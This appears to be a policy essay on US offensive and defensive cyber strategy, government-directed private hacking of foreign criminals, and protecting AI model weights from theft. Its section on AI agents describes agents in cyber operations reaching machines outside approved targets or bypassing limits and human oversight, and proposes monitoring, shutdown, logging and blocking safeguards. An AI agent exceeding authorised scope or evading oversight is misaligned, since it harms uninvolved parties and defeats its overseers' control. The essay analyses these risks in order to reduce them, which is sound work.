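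Even so, it doesn't show that hunting saved Ukraine's networks as a whole. Ukraine had spent years strengthening its defences after Russian attacks on its power grid, companies such as Microsoft helped once the war began, and Russia may have expected to win too quickly to need more destructive attacks. Hunting on government networks also didn't protect Viasat, an American satellite company whose service the Ukrainian military used. Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of its customers' modems about an hour before the invasion.

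### SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon

Defend forward had been American policy for more than two years when FireEye, a private company, discovered one of the largest espionage campaigns against the United States. FireEye found it in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers went further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

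Cyber Command was looking abroad, but the SolarWinds hackers had got in through an American supplier and used servers they rented inside the United States. American law largely prevents the military and the NSA from monitoring private networks at home. Hunting overseas couldn't make up for that, and letting the military watch everyone's traffic would have created a different problem. SolarWinds therefore supports Monarez and Goldman's emphasis on companies more than it supports the doctrine as Cyber Command was practising it.

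Supporters of persistent engagement can reply that the United States should have been more persistent. The White House responded with the kind of vague threat that Fischerkeller and Harknett criticise, and in April 2021 it imposed sanctions and expelled Russian diplomats. But if supporters treat every failure as a sign that the government did too little, no outcome can count against the theory.

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group whose hijacked routers the FBI cleaned in December 2023, exposed another weakness. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that the group had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Its victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers stayed inside the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days.

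The group relied on stolen passwords and on tools that administrators already used, so defenders had little malware to capture and publish. Instead, they had to notice when a familiar program did something unusual, which is difficult for a town utility with a few technical staff. Cyber Command could study the group's methods abroad, but somebody still had to search each American network.

The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. Unlike a thief who profits a little every week, Volt Typhoon would get most of the value of its access from using it once. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as a warning, which suggests that China was itself using the access as a deterrent.

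Persistent engagement can help remove footholds like Volt Typhoon's, but the threat of retaliation may keep China from using the ones that remain. The Volt Typhoon case therefore supports the Solarium Commission's combination of the two, even if Rovner is right that the commission explained it badly.

### Escalation, consent and missing measures

When Cyber Command published its new approach in 2018, Healey agreed in *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace* that its forces needed to be more active. But he warned that working in other countries' networks year after year would increase the chance of mistakes and miscalculation, and might be incompatible with an open internet. An adversary that finds American hackers in its power company's networks can't easily tell whether they are watching its spies or preparing to cut off the electricity. Healey added that the approach might not work,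 a possibility the command's document did not address.

Harknett told Fifth Domain that restraint had been the more dangerous policy because it had encouraged others to become more aggressive. Miller and Pollard expect repeated contact to help each side learn what the other will tolerate, but they warn that a government may respond to a cyber operation with something other than hacking. No publicly known defend forward operation has led to a military clash, which offers some reassurance about peacetime but little evidence about a crisis. Fischerkeller and colleagues concede that nobody knows how cyber operations would affect a crisis between nuclear powers, because no such crisis has yet involved them.

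Allied consent is straightforward for hunting, which requires an invitation, but much less so for disruption. In 2016 Cyber Command deleted Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries, after American officials had argued over whether to tell the governments of those countries, some of them European allies. After the 2018 election operation, a Russian news site linked to the Internet Research Agency claimed that the attackers had also wiped servers it rented in Sweden and Estonia. The site is unreliable, but its claim illustrates how easily an operation against Russia could affect servers in a friendly country.

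The political scientist Max Smeets has argued that hostile governments could exploit such friction by routing their operations through allied countries. He proposed that NATO members agree in advance on when one of them may act on another's networks. Such an agreement would still leave out the company that owns the server. The company could lose other customers' data in an operation its own government had approved, and secrecy might prevent it from learning why.

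The hardest problem may be measuring whether the strategy works. In a 2018 assessment of it, Smeets and Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, treated American superiority and a more stable cyberspace as separate outcomes because the United States could achieve one without the other. Cyber Command publishes the number of its deployments and malware samples, but these figures measure effort, not whether adversaries achieved less. The same is true of the number of domains seized in a takedown.

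Supporters of persistent engagement have held deterrence to a demanding test. In *Ten Years In*, Goldman cites a 32% rise in cyberattacks between early 2017 and early 2018 as part of her evidence that the old strategy was failing. By that standard persistent engagement has failed too, since SolarWinds came to light after 2018 and Volt Typhoon continued its intrusions for years. A raw count is unfair to both policies because it doesn't show how many attacks there would have been without them. More useful measures would be how long intruders stay before someone finds them and how long they take to recover after being disrupted. Cyber Command could give these figures to independent researchers in confidence. Otherwise, outsiders will have to rely on a few well-reported cases.

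### Washington's strategy and Tokyo's law

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, keeps the idea of acting early but uses neither doctrine's name. It promises to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks". The administration also wants to respond to attacks by means other than hacking, and to give companies incentives to identify and disrupt hostile networks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) compares the section on shaping adversaries' behaviour to layered deterrence. It also likens the proposed role for companies to hack-back, which raises legal questions.

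The administration released the strategy without the action plan it had promised. The July attacks on American water systems came less than five months later. The government may have stopped other campaigns that nobody has heard about, but early action abroad did not remove the need to change default passwords.

Japan has put more of its rules into public law. In May 2025 its parliament passed legislation on "active cyber defence", to take effect in stages by 2027. Police officers, and in more serious cases the armed forces, may enter and disable servers being used for an attack, including servers abroad. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, but in an emergency they can inform it afterwards. The government may also analyse technical data, such as internet addresses, from communications that cross Japan's borders, but not the content of messages or purely domestic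 traffic. Operators of critical infrastructure must report intrusions.

The American approach gives the military more freedom to repeat operations quickly, and much of its legal basis remains secret. Japan's law specifies more clearly what companies must report and who can authorise an operation that affects them. The law is too new to show whether its independent commission will prevent mistakes or mainly cause delay. The commission can't supply a foreign government's consent, so Japan faces the same difficulty as the United States when a target server is in a friendly country.

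### Small losses and decisive thefts

In its strategy, the United States also promises to secure AI data centres and models, and to use AI agents for both defence and disruption. Continuous disruption works best against losses that are frequent, small and recoverable, and the theft of model weights may be none of these. Persistent engagement may therefore be poorly suited to preventing such theft, even though AI developers face the same foreign intelligence services as other targets.

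Suppose one group steals $2 million worth of designs every week, while another has a 2% chance each week of copying a developer's best model. If the second group is active for n weeks, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The table compares a group that works without interruption with one that Cyber Command keeps offline for half of each year.

| Illustrative figures | No disruption | Offline half the time |
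|---|---|---|
| Value of designs stolen in one year | $104m | $52m |
| Chance that a thief has the weights after one year | 65% | 41% |
| Chance that a thief has the weights after two years | 88% | 65% |

Disruption halves the loss of designs, but it leaves about a 40% chance that the weights are stolen within a year. A disrupted group is as likely to have succeeded after two years as an undisrupted group is after one. The developer can't undo the theft by disrupting the thieves later, since their copy will still work.

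Delaying a theft can still be useful. Developers often replace their best models within months, so weights stolen two years late may no longer help a competitor catch up. Delay helps less if the danger comes from what the model can do, because a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after a better one appears.

Some copying of AI models does fit persistence theory. In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers, which it may collect through many accounts over a long period. Each request captures very little of the model's ability, and the developer can detect and close accounts while the copying is under way. The developer does this persistent work because it sees the requests and controls the service. Cyber Command could add little unless the accounts led to a foreign network it already knew.

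AI may also make the older methods less effective. Publishing captured malware hurts an attacker who spent months writing it, but if AI agents can rebuild a tool in an hour, persistent engagement raises the cost of an attempt, C, much less than it did. Taking away servers, stolen passwords and trusted contacts should set attackers back for longer.

Defend forward is probably most useful for protecting model weights before a theft, when hackers may imitate a developer's login page, break into one of its suppliers or rent a server to receive the files. Intelligence agencies may recognise the group, while the developer knows which employees and systems the preparations would expose. Disrupting these preparations avoids the need to undo a theft, the problem that makes later disruption so weak.

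Defending forward still depends on finding the preparations. An employee who copies the files may need no foreign server, and a careful intelligence service may leave few signs until it is inside. A mistaken operation could also damage an innocent company's server in an allied country. The government should therefore warn the developer as soon as it has credible evidence, even before it is sure who is responsible, so that the developer can close the route while officials decide whether to act abroad. If officials withhold the warning to protect an operation, they may learn more about the hackers, but the model may be stolen in the meantime. Disrupting the group's servers requires better evidence, as well as the consent of any friendly country where the servers are located.

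## Letting companies hack back

A security company that traces an attack to a rented server abroad can tell the FBI, warn other victims or ask a court to seize the attacker's domains, but American law does not let it break into the server. Hack-back means entering or disrupting an attacker's systems on a private victim's own authority. Companies, scholars and politicians have argued about it for years. In August 2026 President Trump chose a different arrangement, in which the government selects companies to hack foreign criminals on its behalf.

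### What the law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and take information from it, or to deliberately damage one by sending it code or commands. It protects practically every computer connected to the internet, including foreign machines whose use affects American commerce. It has no exception for self-defence, so a bank that traces its stolen records to a hijacked hospital server needs the hospital's permission to enter the server, even if the bank is sure that criminals put the records there.

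Section 1030(f) of the Act exempts the lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work of government agencies. A bank acting on its own behalf can't use that exemption, but a contractor working for federal law enforcement might be able to.

Companies have several options between blocking an attack and destroying the attacker's machine.

| Measure | What the company does | Whose machine it affects | Position under the Act |
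|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Filters traffic and fixes weaknesses | Its own | Lawful |
| Honeypot | Runs a decoy server and watches intruders use it | Its own | Generally lawful |
| Canary token | Plants a file that sends an alert when someone opens it | Possibly the thief's | Probably lawful if it only sends an alert |
| Reconnaissance | Enters the attacker's server to look around | The attacker's, or another victim's | Forbidden |
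| Retrieval | Deletes its stolen files from that server | The attacker's, or another victim's | Forbidden |
| Destruction | Wipes the server | The attacker's, or another victim's | Forbidden |

Even the milder measures need care. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* advises companies to audit their honeypots and canary tokens.

### Slow government, capable victims

The best argument for hack-back is that a victim can sometimes act in time to prevent harm. Suppose a thief copies an AI developer's model weights to a rented server on Friday night and plans to collect them on Sunday. The developer's staff find the server on Saturday. The police would have to open a case, identify the hosting company and probably ask a foreign government for help, and by then the thief would have the files. Even a fast government operation, the FBI's cleaning of the Exchange servers in 2021, came about six weeks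 after Microsoft disclosed the problem.

Some victims are also very capable. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes large companies that run vast infrastructure and want to hack back, some with intelligence capabilities to match a state's. In January 2010, *The New York Times* reported that Google engineers investigating a Chinese intrusion had got into a computer in Taiwan, where they found evidence of attacks on more than 30 other companies. The other companies benefited from Google's access to that computer, which the Act, read literally, would probably forbid.

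Wyatt Hoffman and Ariel Levite made this case most carefully in *Private Sector Cyber Defense*, a 2017 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argued that governments can't protect most companies and that some companies already go beyond passive defence, so it would be better to set limits than to pretend nobody does it. Their model was the armed guards that shipping companies hired to protect their ships from Somali pirates. Governments, insurers and the industry developed standards for the guards, and insurers had a financial reason to favour ships that used reputable ones. Hoffman and Levite hoped that insurers could similarly reward companies for using competent, restrained cyber defenders.

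The comparison works better for standards than for targeting. A guard can see the boat he fires at, while a company usually can't see who is using a foreign server. Mistakes happen even when the target is visible. In 2012 Italian marines protecting an oil tanker killed two Indian fishermen whom they apparently took for pirates, which began a diplomatic dispute that lasted years.

### The wrong server in the wrong country

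Attackers often work through machines that belong to other victims. The routers that Volt Typhoon hijacked were in American homes and offices, so a power company that struck back at them could have cut off an uninvolved household or business from the internet. Even a correctly identified criminal may share a rented server with innocent customers. Deleting stolen files helps only if the thief has made no other copy, which the victim cannot reliably check.

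Foreign law is a separate obstacle, because Britain and most other European countries make unauthorised access to computers a crime and Congress can't change that. If an American company hacked into a server in Germany, its German staff might be prosecuted even if the US government had approved the hack. A foreign government might also mistake the company for an American agency, particularly if the company had done government work before, and retaliate against the United States.

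Supporters of hack-back in Congress tried to deal with some of these problems. Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. The bill would have given a defence against federal prosecution to victims who left their own networks to identify an attacker, disrupt an attack in progress or watch the attacker's behaviour. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not have destroyed other people's data, recklessly injured anyone or done more than was necessary on an intermediary's computer.

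The bill left companies to make the riskiest judgement, which was whether they had identified the right attacker. It also preserved injured people's right to sue, and included a warning that defenders should take extreme care not to break other countries' laws. A cautious general counsel would probably have advised against relying on the bill, but an overconfident company might have gone ahead. Neither version of the bill became law.

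Other legislators looked to the Constitution, which lets Congress grant letters of marque, licences for private shipowners to capture enemy vessels. In August 2025 David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, proposed letting the president issue them against cybercriminals. In the War of 1812, American privateers had to post a bond of $5,000 or $10,000, and a prize court decided afterwards whether each capture was lawful. Courts could do that because the privateer brought the ship into port. A company that wipes a foreign server has no captured property for a judge to examine, and the server's owner may never learn whom to sue. Most maritime powers renounced privateering in an 1856 declaration, which the United States did not sign.

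### From a denial in March to a programme in August

In December 2025, Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that a draft Trump administration strategy would enlist companies against criminal and state-sponsored hackers. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) mentions earlier speculation that the strategy might even authorise hack-back. The version published in March 2026 promised only incentives for companies to identify and disrupt hostile networks.

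Officials then played down the idea. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, did not expect companies to do offensive hacking, according to Briefly's *National cyber director doesn't envision industry doing offensive hacking*, a summary of a Nextgov report. Companies would supply intelligence and defensive help, while Cyber Command and the intelligence and law enforcement agencies kept the offensive work. Defense One (2026) reported in April that many contractors supported the effort but were still unsure what the government wanted and asked where defence ended and offence began.

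Trump's memorandum of 12 August, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), went further than Cairncross had suggested because companies would carry out the operations themselves, though only under government direction. It was narrower than the reported draft because it covered criminal groups but not foreign governments.

The administration justified the programme by the scale of online crime. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts reported consumer losses in 2025 at more than $20.8 billion. That is a good reason to act against fraud, but the figure is little help in estimating how much of the loss private hacking would prevent. If the operations resemble earlier takedowns, many gangs will rebuild.

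### One operation, from proposal to report

The memorandum puts the programme under the National Coordination Center, which Trump established through an immigration order in January 2025. The programme has two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. A company must pass vetting and sign a contract with one of those departments before it can take part.

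Suppose a ransomware gang encrypts the records of an Ohio hospital group, and a participating company traces the gang to a server in Moldova. Under the memorandum, the operation would go roughly as follows:

1. The hospital group gives the company its records of the attack under a commercial agreement, which the company must disclose to the centre.
2. The company sends the centre a proposal, called a package, on a standard template. It can propose a surveillance operation, which secretly collects information from the server, or an effects operation, which disrupts or destroys something.
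3. Officials check that the operation won't interfere with the work of diplomats, soldiers, spies or other investigators. They also decide whether the gang is a permitted target. The Justice Department reviews any operation directed at an American and obtains a judge's permission if the law requires it.
4. The two directors consult each other and give the company written approval and instructions. It may not act before then.
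5. The company enters the server under government supervision. If it discovers that it has gone beyond the approved limits, for instance by reaching a machine in the United States, it must stop, limit what it keeps and immediately notify the centre, which tells the Justice Department.
6. The company reports what it did and learned. Officials decide at least once a year whether it can remain in the programme.

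A classified annex governs part of this process, so the real sequence may differ. The memorandum also leaves much of the detail to procedures that the directors had 60 days to write.

In a discussion that the Institute for Security and Technology published as *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), Nick Leiserson doubted that the programme could be both fast and well coordinated. The government wants companies because they are quick, but a company that moves quickly may alert suspects whom prosecutors are about to indict. Checking with every agency prevents that but uses up the time the company was supposed to save. Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, points out that the first Trump administration removed a similar review of military operations in 2018.

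A week's delay may be tolerable for the hospital group, since the gang will still be extorting other victims, but it would be much too long for the developer, because the thief will collect its model weights on Sunday.

### Who counts as a criminal group

The permitted targets are all foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the American government, Americans or American interests, except those that formally belong to a foreign state or are "wholly operated" at its direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

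CSIS reads the memorandum as forbidding operations against groups associated with a state, but the word "wholly" makes the text more permissive. A Russian gang that steals for itself and occasionally works for Russian intelligence can still be a target. CSIS also warns that telling criminals from state hackers could take months of intelligence work, because some groups take state money or orders and some state hackers commit crimes on the side. The presumption avoids that delay by letting officials go ahead when they don't know whether they are targeting criminals or state hackers, which increases the risk of hitting a foreign government by mistake.

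Suppose foreign governments wholly control 20 of 100 suspected groups. Intelligence agencies have clear evidence about 12 of the 20, so officials exclude those and treat the other 88 groups as criminals. Eight of the 88, or 9%, actually belong to a state. If companies attacked 30 of the 88 at random, they would hit two or three state-run groups. These figures are invented, but the error will grow wherever governments hide their involvement well.

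The memorandum limits the harm such a mistake could do. The directors can't approve an operation likely to cause death or serious injury, or likely to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. A company that comes to believe an approved operation may have such a result must notify the centre immediately. But this test doesn't exclude an operation with a small chance of killing someone. Just Security notes that keeping a cyber operation below the legal thresholds is not straightforward.

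The limit does even less to prevent retaliation, since a government can respond to an operation well short of force. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that adversaries who cooperate with criminals could step up their own attacks, including against the participating companies. A foreign government could also copy the American programme and license its own companies to hack American companies it calls criminal. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* points to China's revision of its defence mobilisation law 16 days after the memorandum. That is a short time in which to rewrite a national law, so the timing is weak evidence that China was responding.

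The memorandum also doesn't define crime precisely. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told the Institute for Security and Technology's panel that he couldn't rule out surveillance of foreign groups trying to influence American politics, though he hoped existing law would forbid it. CSIS expects the administration to include Mexican drug cartels. Companies willing to disrupt a ransomware gang may refuse to act against cartels, because the cartels could murder their employees.

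### Why this is contracting and not hack-back

The memorandum gives victims no right to retaliate, although law firms have described the programme as hack-back, for example in Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). The hospital group can supply evidence and its contractor can suggest an operation, but government officials decide whether and how it happens. The company then acts on the government's behalf and under its legal authority.

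Bailey stressed that the memorandum creates no new authority and can't override the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The memorandum's wording closely follows the Act's exemption, describing the operations as part of lawful investigatory, protective or intelligence work by federal law enforcement. A company that attacked a gang without approval would be in the same legal position as before August 2026. A company that joins may even lose some freedom. Bailey explained that some of the legal powers companies have to protect their own services don't apply when they act for the government, because those powers were never meant to help officials avoid constitutional limits on searches.

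Chertoff therefore expects the participants to be mainly defence and intelligence contractors and small specialist hacking firms, while many victims only supply information. Contractors have long given the government hacking tools and access to networks, but Leiserson saw telling them to carry out the operations too as a departure from past practice.

This control removes the biggest fault of hack-back, that an angry victim judges its own case. But a contractor could still get more work by proposing more targets. Jason Kikta, another member of the panel, criticised the programme's incentives and called it farcical to think that companies could identify attackers better than the NSA. His objection has less force if the intelligence agencies really check each target. The presumption weakens that check, because a contractor's claim that a group is independent can stand when the agencies know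 nothing about the group.

Requiring the contractor to look for evidence against its own proposal would help, as would having a separate team assess the target. The government should also pay a fixed rate for completed work rather than pay per server disabled.

### Bonds, lawsuits and foreign prosecutors

The procedures must let the two departments require a participating company to keep at least $1 million in a bond or escrow account, which it would forfeit if it broke its contract. The departments don't have to require this, however, and $1 million matters far more to a firm of twenty people than to a large defence contractor.

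This bond may do nothing for innocent victims, unlike the bond a court requires before a company seizes a domain. The memorandum provides for forfeiture but doesn't direct any of the money to injured third parties, and it creates no right they could enforce against the government.

An injured party could try to sue the company. Suppose the officials approve deleting a gang's files in Moldova, and the company also deletes a clinic's records on the same server. According to Chertoff, contractors can have immunity from state lawsuits over what the federal government told them to do. But in a recent case involving the contractor Fluor, the Supreme Court held that this protection doesn't cover conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise. The company would have a reasonable defence for deleting the gang's files but a poor one for deleting the clinic's records.

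Criminal liability is just as unsettled. Federal officers have some immunity from state prosecution when they carry out their duties, but Chertoff finds it unclear whether private contractors share it. No general immunity covers federal crimes, so the government would have to address those in the contract or a separate letter. It can't promise immunity under Moldovan law. Bailey concluded that companies are "buying a lot of risk without much protection". Jen Ellis, also on the panel, thought large companies might prefer to subcontract the work to firms without foreign operations, though it isn't clear whether the programme allows that.

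CSIS wants Congress to give participants blanket legal protection at first and reconsider it after a year. That would attract companies, but mistakes are most likely in the first year, when procedures are least tested. It would be better to protect a company only for what it does within its written instructions. The government could then compensate innocent people for damage the company does while following those instructions, since the government chose the target.

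### After the October deadline

The operating procedures were due by 11 October 2026. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still filling leadership posts and had not settled how to pay or protect companies. Pay is also a legal question, because federal law generally stops agencies from accepting free services. Leiserson had noted in August that the administration had shown no budget for the programme.

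Later that month, the lawyers Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) also warned participants, in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*, about the gap in their legal protection. By late November there was still no public sign of finished procedures, a list of participating companies or a first operation, though some of this may be secret.

The officials monitoring the programme have also changed. The directors owe a status report by 8 February 2027 to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director. Cairncross lost the post of national cyber director in November, and *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is acting in his place. Stephen Miller, previously the homeland security adviser, is now White House chief of staff, according to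 Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Neither change was publicly connected to the programme, but new officials will have to decide how much risk to accept in it.

CSIS suggests starting with a pilot project, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. That seems the right way to begin, because a seizure has a measurable result and does less collateral damage than wiping a server, and officials can return the money if they seize the wrong wallet.

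### AI agents under written approval

Just Security observes that nothing in the memorandum prevents a participating company from using AI agents. Crowell & Moring says that the memorandum encourages automation. The relevant passage directs the National Coordination Center to automate parts of the programme where appropriate. This could just mean processing proposals faster, and the passage does not mention autonomous hacking.

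Written approval is hard to apply to AI agents because officials can approve a list of servers and permitted actions, but an agent chooses its own steps after the operation starts. If an agent takes 5,000 actions in one operation, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of affecting a machine outside the approved list, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will. Across 200 such operations, about ten would affect a machine outside the list. The company's duty to stop begins only when it discovers the error, and by then the agent may have taken hundreds more steps.

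The liability problem also gets worse. Chertoff argues that an agent that bypasses its limits or human oversight is by definition acting outside government supervision, which could expose the company to lawsuits and prosecution. Crowell & Moring adds that the company could lose its bond. A company could therefore be liable for something its software did in seconds, even if the company obeyed every instruction.

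Just Security proposes eight safeguards for operations that use AI:

1. Companies test the systems in realistic but isolated copies of computer networks before using them.
2. Senior officials certify that each system is fit for use, political leaders decide whether its use is appropriate, and Congress receives both decisions and the reasons for them.
3. Monitoring software watches the systems in real time.
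4. Operators can restrict a system or shut it down, and have the training to do so.
5. Each system keeps detailed logs that nobody can alter.
6. Officials approve AI operations only against targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
7. Companies face heavier penalties for negligence, recklessness or breach of contract.
8. Companies report more fully when a system exceeds its limits, and the centre tells Congress and as much as possible to the public.

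Restricting what an agent can do should come first, because logs and penalties take effect only after the damage is done. The government could require companies to run separate software that blocks the agent from connecting to any machine that hasn't been approved. This wouldn't protect a clinic that shares an approved server with a gang, so a person should still authorise any deletion. Waiting for authorisation would slow companies down somewhat, but surveillance could continue in the meantime.

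Heavier penalties also make sense, since $1 million is little compared with the damage an agent could do across many networks. But if the penalty depends on a company reporting its own errors, the company has a reason to hide small ones. The centre should therefore receive the logs directly as an operation runs, so that it doesn't have to rely on the company's reports.

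## Protecting AI models held by companies from theft

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, nobody can recall the copy, whereas supervisors can halt an AI agent that strays from its approved targets. Much of cyber defence relies on recovery, which doesn't help against this kind of theft because the developer's own copy still works and there is nothing to rebuild.

### What the thief gets

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused its study of AI security on weights because they are the product of everything a developer spends on training. The study cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use the model. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models process.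 The thief may be able to infer the architecture, meaning the structure the model had before training, from the weights. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and account bans.

Leaked model weights have already proved impossible to recover. Meta's LLaMA spread across file-sharing networks in 2023, and in January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked too. Neither case is known to have involved a foreign intelligence service, so they are not evidence that spies are succeeding in stealing weights.

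Backups and spare servers make an attack on a bank less rewarding, but they don't reduce what a thief gains from copying a model's weights. Other organisations can sometimes limit the harm. For example, if the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, software makers could use the original to find and fix those flaws first. But they would need to know about the theft, and even the developer may not know about it.

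One advantage for defenders is that the files are large. If the hardware limited transfers out of storage to one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, compared with about half an hour at a gigabyte a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others expected them to be ineffective and to severely disrupt legitimate work. A system that sends customers only text needs little bandwidth, but developers also have to move weights between data centres.

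### The penalty for a $10 billion theft

The earlier worked example can show how a valuable model changes the balance between defence and punishment. To deter an attacker, the penalty had to exceed

S = (pB − C) / q

With the defences society would prefer, the necessary penalty was $30 million for a gain (B) of $100 million. This assumed a 0.05 chance of success (p), a cost of $2 million per attempt (C) and a 0.1 chance of punishment (q). If a foreign government values a leading model at $10 billion and the other figures stay the same, the necessary penalty rises to about $5 billion. The table shows how much it would fall with better defences and better attribution.

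| Illustrative figures for a $10bn gain | Chance of success (p) | Chance of punishment (q) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same defences and attribution as before | 0.05 | 0.1 | $4,980m |
| Half of the punishable thefts go unnoticed | 0.05 | 0.05 | $9,960m |
| Better attribution | 0.05 | 0.3 | $1,660m |
| Better defences | 0.01 | 0.1 | $980m |
| Better defences and attribution | 0.01 | 0.3 | $327m |

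On the example's spending curve, cutting the chance of a successful theft from 5% to 1% would cost another $200 million. That is a lot for one company to spend on security, but it lowers the necessary penalty by $4 billion. If the theft would also cost society $10 billion, the spending pays for itself even if it deters no one, because it reduces the expected loss by $400 million.

Governments can impose penalties of several billion dollars on companies. In 2019 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said American restrictions would reduce the company's output by $30 billion over two years. But an intelligence service that steals a model has no export business to lose. A government could punish companies from that service's country instead, but it would have to accept some damage to its own trade. A rival may doubt that the government would accept this damage over a theft it can't prove in public.

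Denial alone is not realistic either. Without any threat of punishment, defenders would have to cut the chance of a successful theft to one in 5,000 to make an attempt not worthwhile, and nobody could confirm that they had done so. Still, the more a thief stands to gain, the more a government should rely on preventing and detecting theft, with punishment as a supplement.

### How quickly a stolen model loses value

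Developers replace their best models so often that $10 billion may seem far too high. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how quickly models become outdated: between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

If a model's value to a thief fell at the same rate, a $10 billion model would be worth $1.25 billion after two years, and the penalty needed to deter its theft would have fallen from about $5 billion to $605 million. The penalty would take almost four and a half years to fall to the original $30 million. The true rate could be faster or slower, since a model's value also depends on what competitors have released.

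The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the greatest risk is the theft of models that developers are still testing or using internally. When it was published in 2025, experts estimated that Chinese AI was 7 to 10 months behind American AI. A Chinese developer that stole an unreleased model could close that gap. It could also use the stolen model to generate training data or automate research for its next model, so some of the benefit would remain after the stolen model became outdated.

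Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen, stays dangerous as a model gets older, but skill at exploiting flaws in known software becomes less useful as defenders fix them. Developers can therefore concentrate their most expensive protection on new models and on older ones with lasting dangerous abilities, and relax it for the rest.

### RAND's five security levels

How well a company can protect its model weights depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed about 30 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with guns. It defined five security levels (SLs) based on the attackers each should withstand. Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

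| Level | What it should probably withstand | Some of the safeguards it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
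| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

A developer can't make up for a gap in one area of security by spending more on another. Excellent software security won't stop an attacker who bribes an employee or finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company used to fighting criminals may never have considered them.

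In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. To sell access to a model, a developer has to connect it to the internet, and RAND did not think standard products and practices could protect a connected system from a determined and capable state. SL5 would confine the weights to an isolated network except in production use, which would need hardware that was not yet available. RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies to implement all the measures. These agencies have experience protecting top-secret material and know of attacks that companies can't study, since most of the major state operations known to RAND's experts never became public.

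The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is nevertheless building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt.

Even SL5 would not protect everything a rival wants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the methods behind a model are harder to protect than its weights, because they are spread across code, documents and researchers' memories. An engineer can explain a new training technique from memory but can't memorise two terabytes of weights.

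### What developers claim, and who checks

Developers have been cautious about claiming they can stop states from stealing their models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced protections against most thieves, including organised criminals. It did not claim protection against state programmes that target the company specifically or against the most sophisticated insiders. This is roughly SL3 with part of the insider threat left out. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security comparable to SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do, but a recommendation is not evidence that the safeguards are in place.

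In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers had just about finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on SL4. This is an informed guess, as the speaker acknowledged that no developer had stated this publicly.

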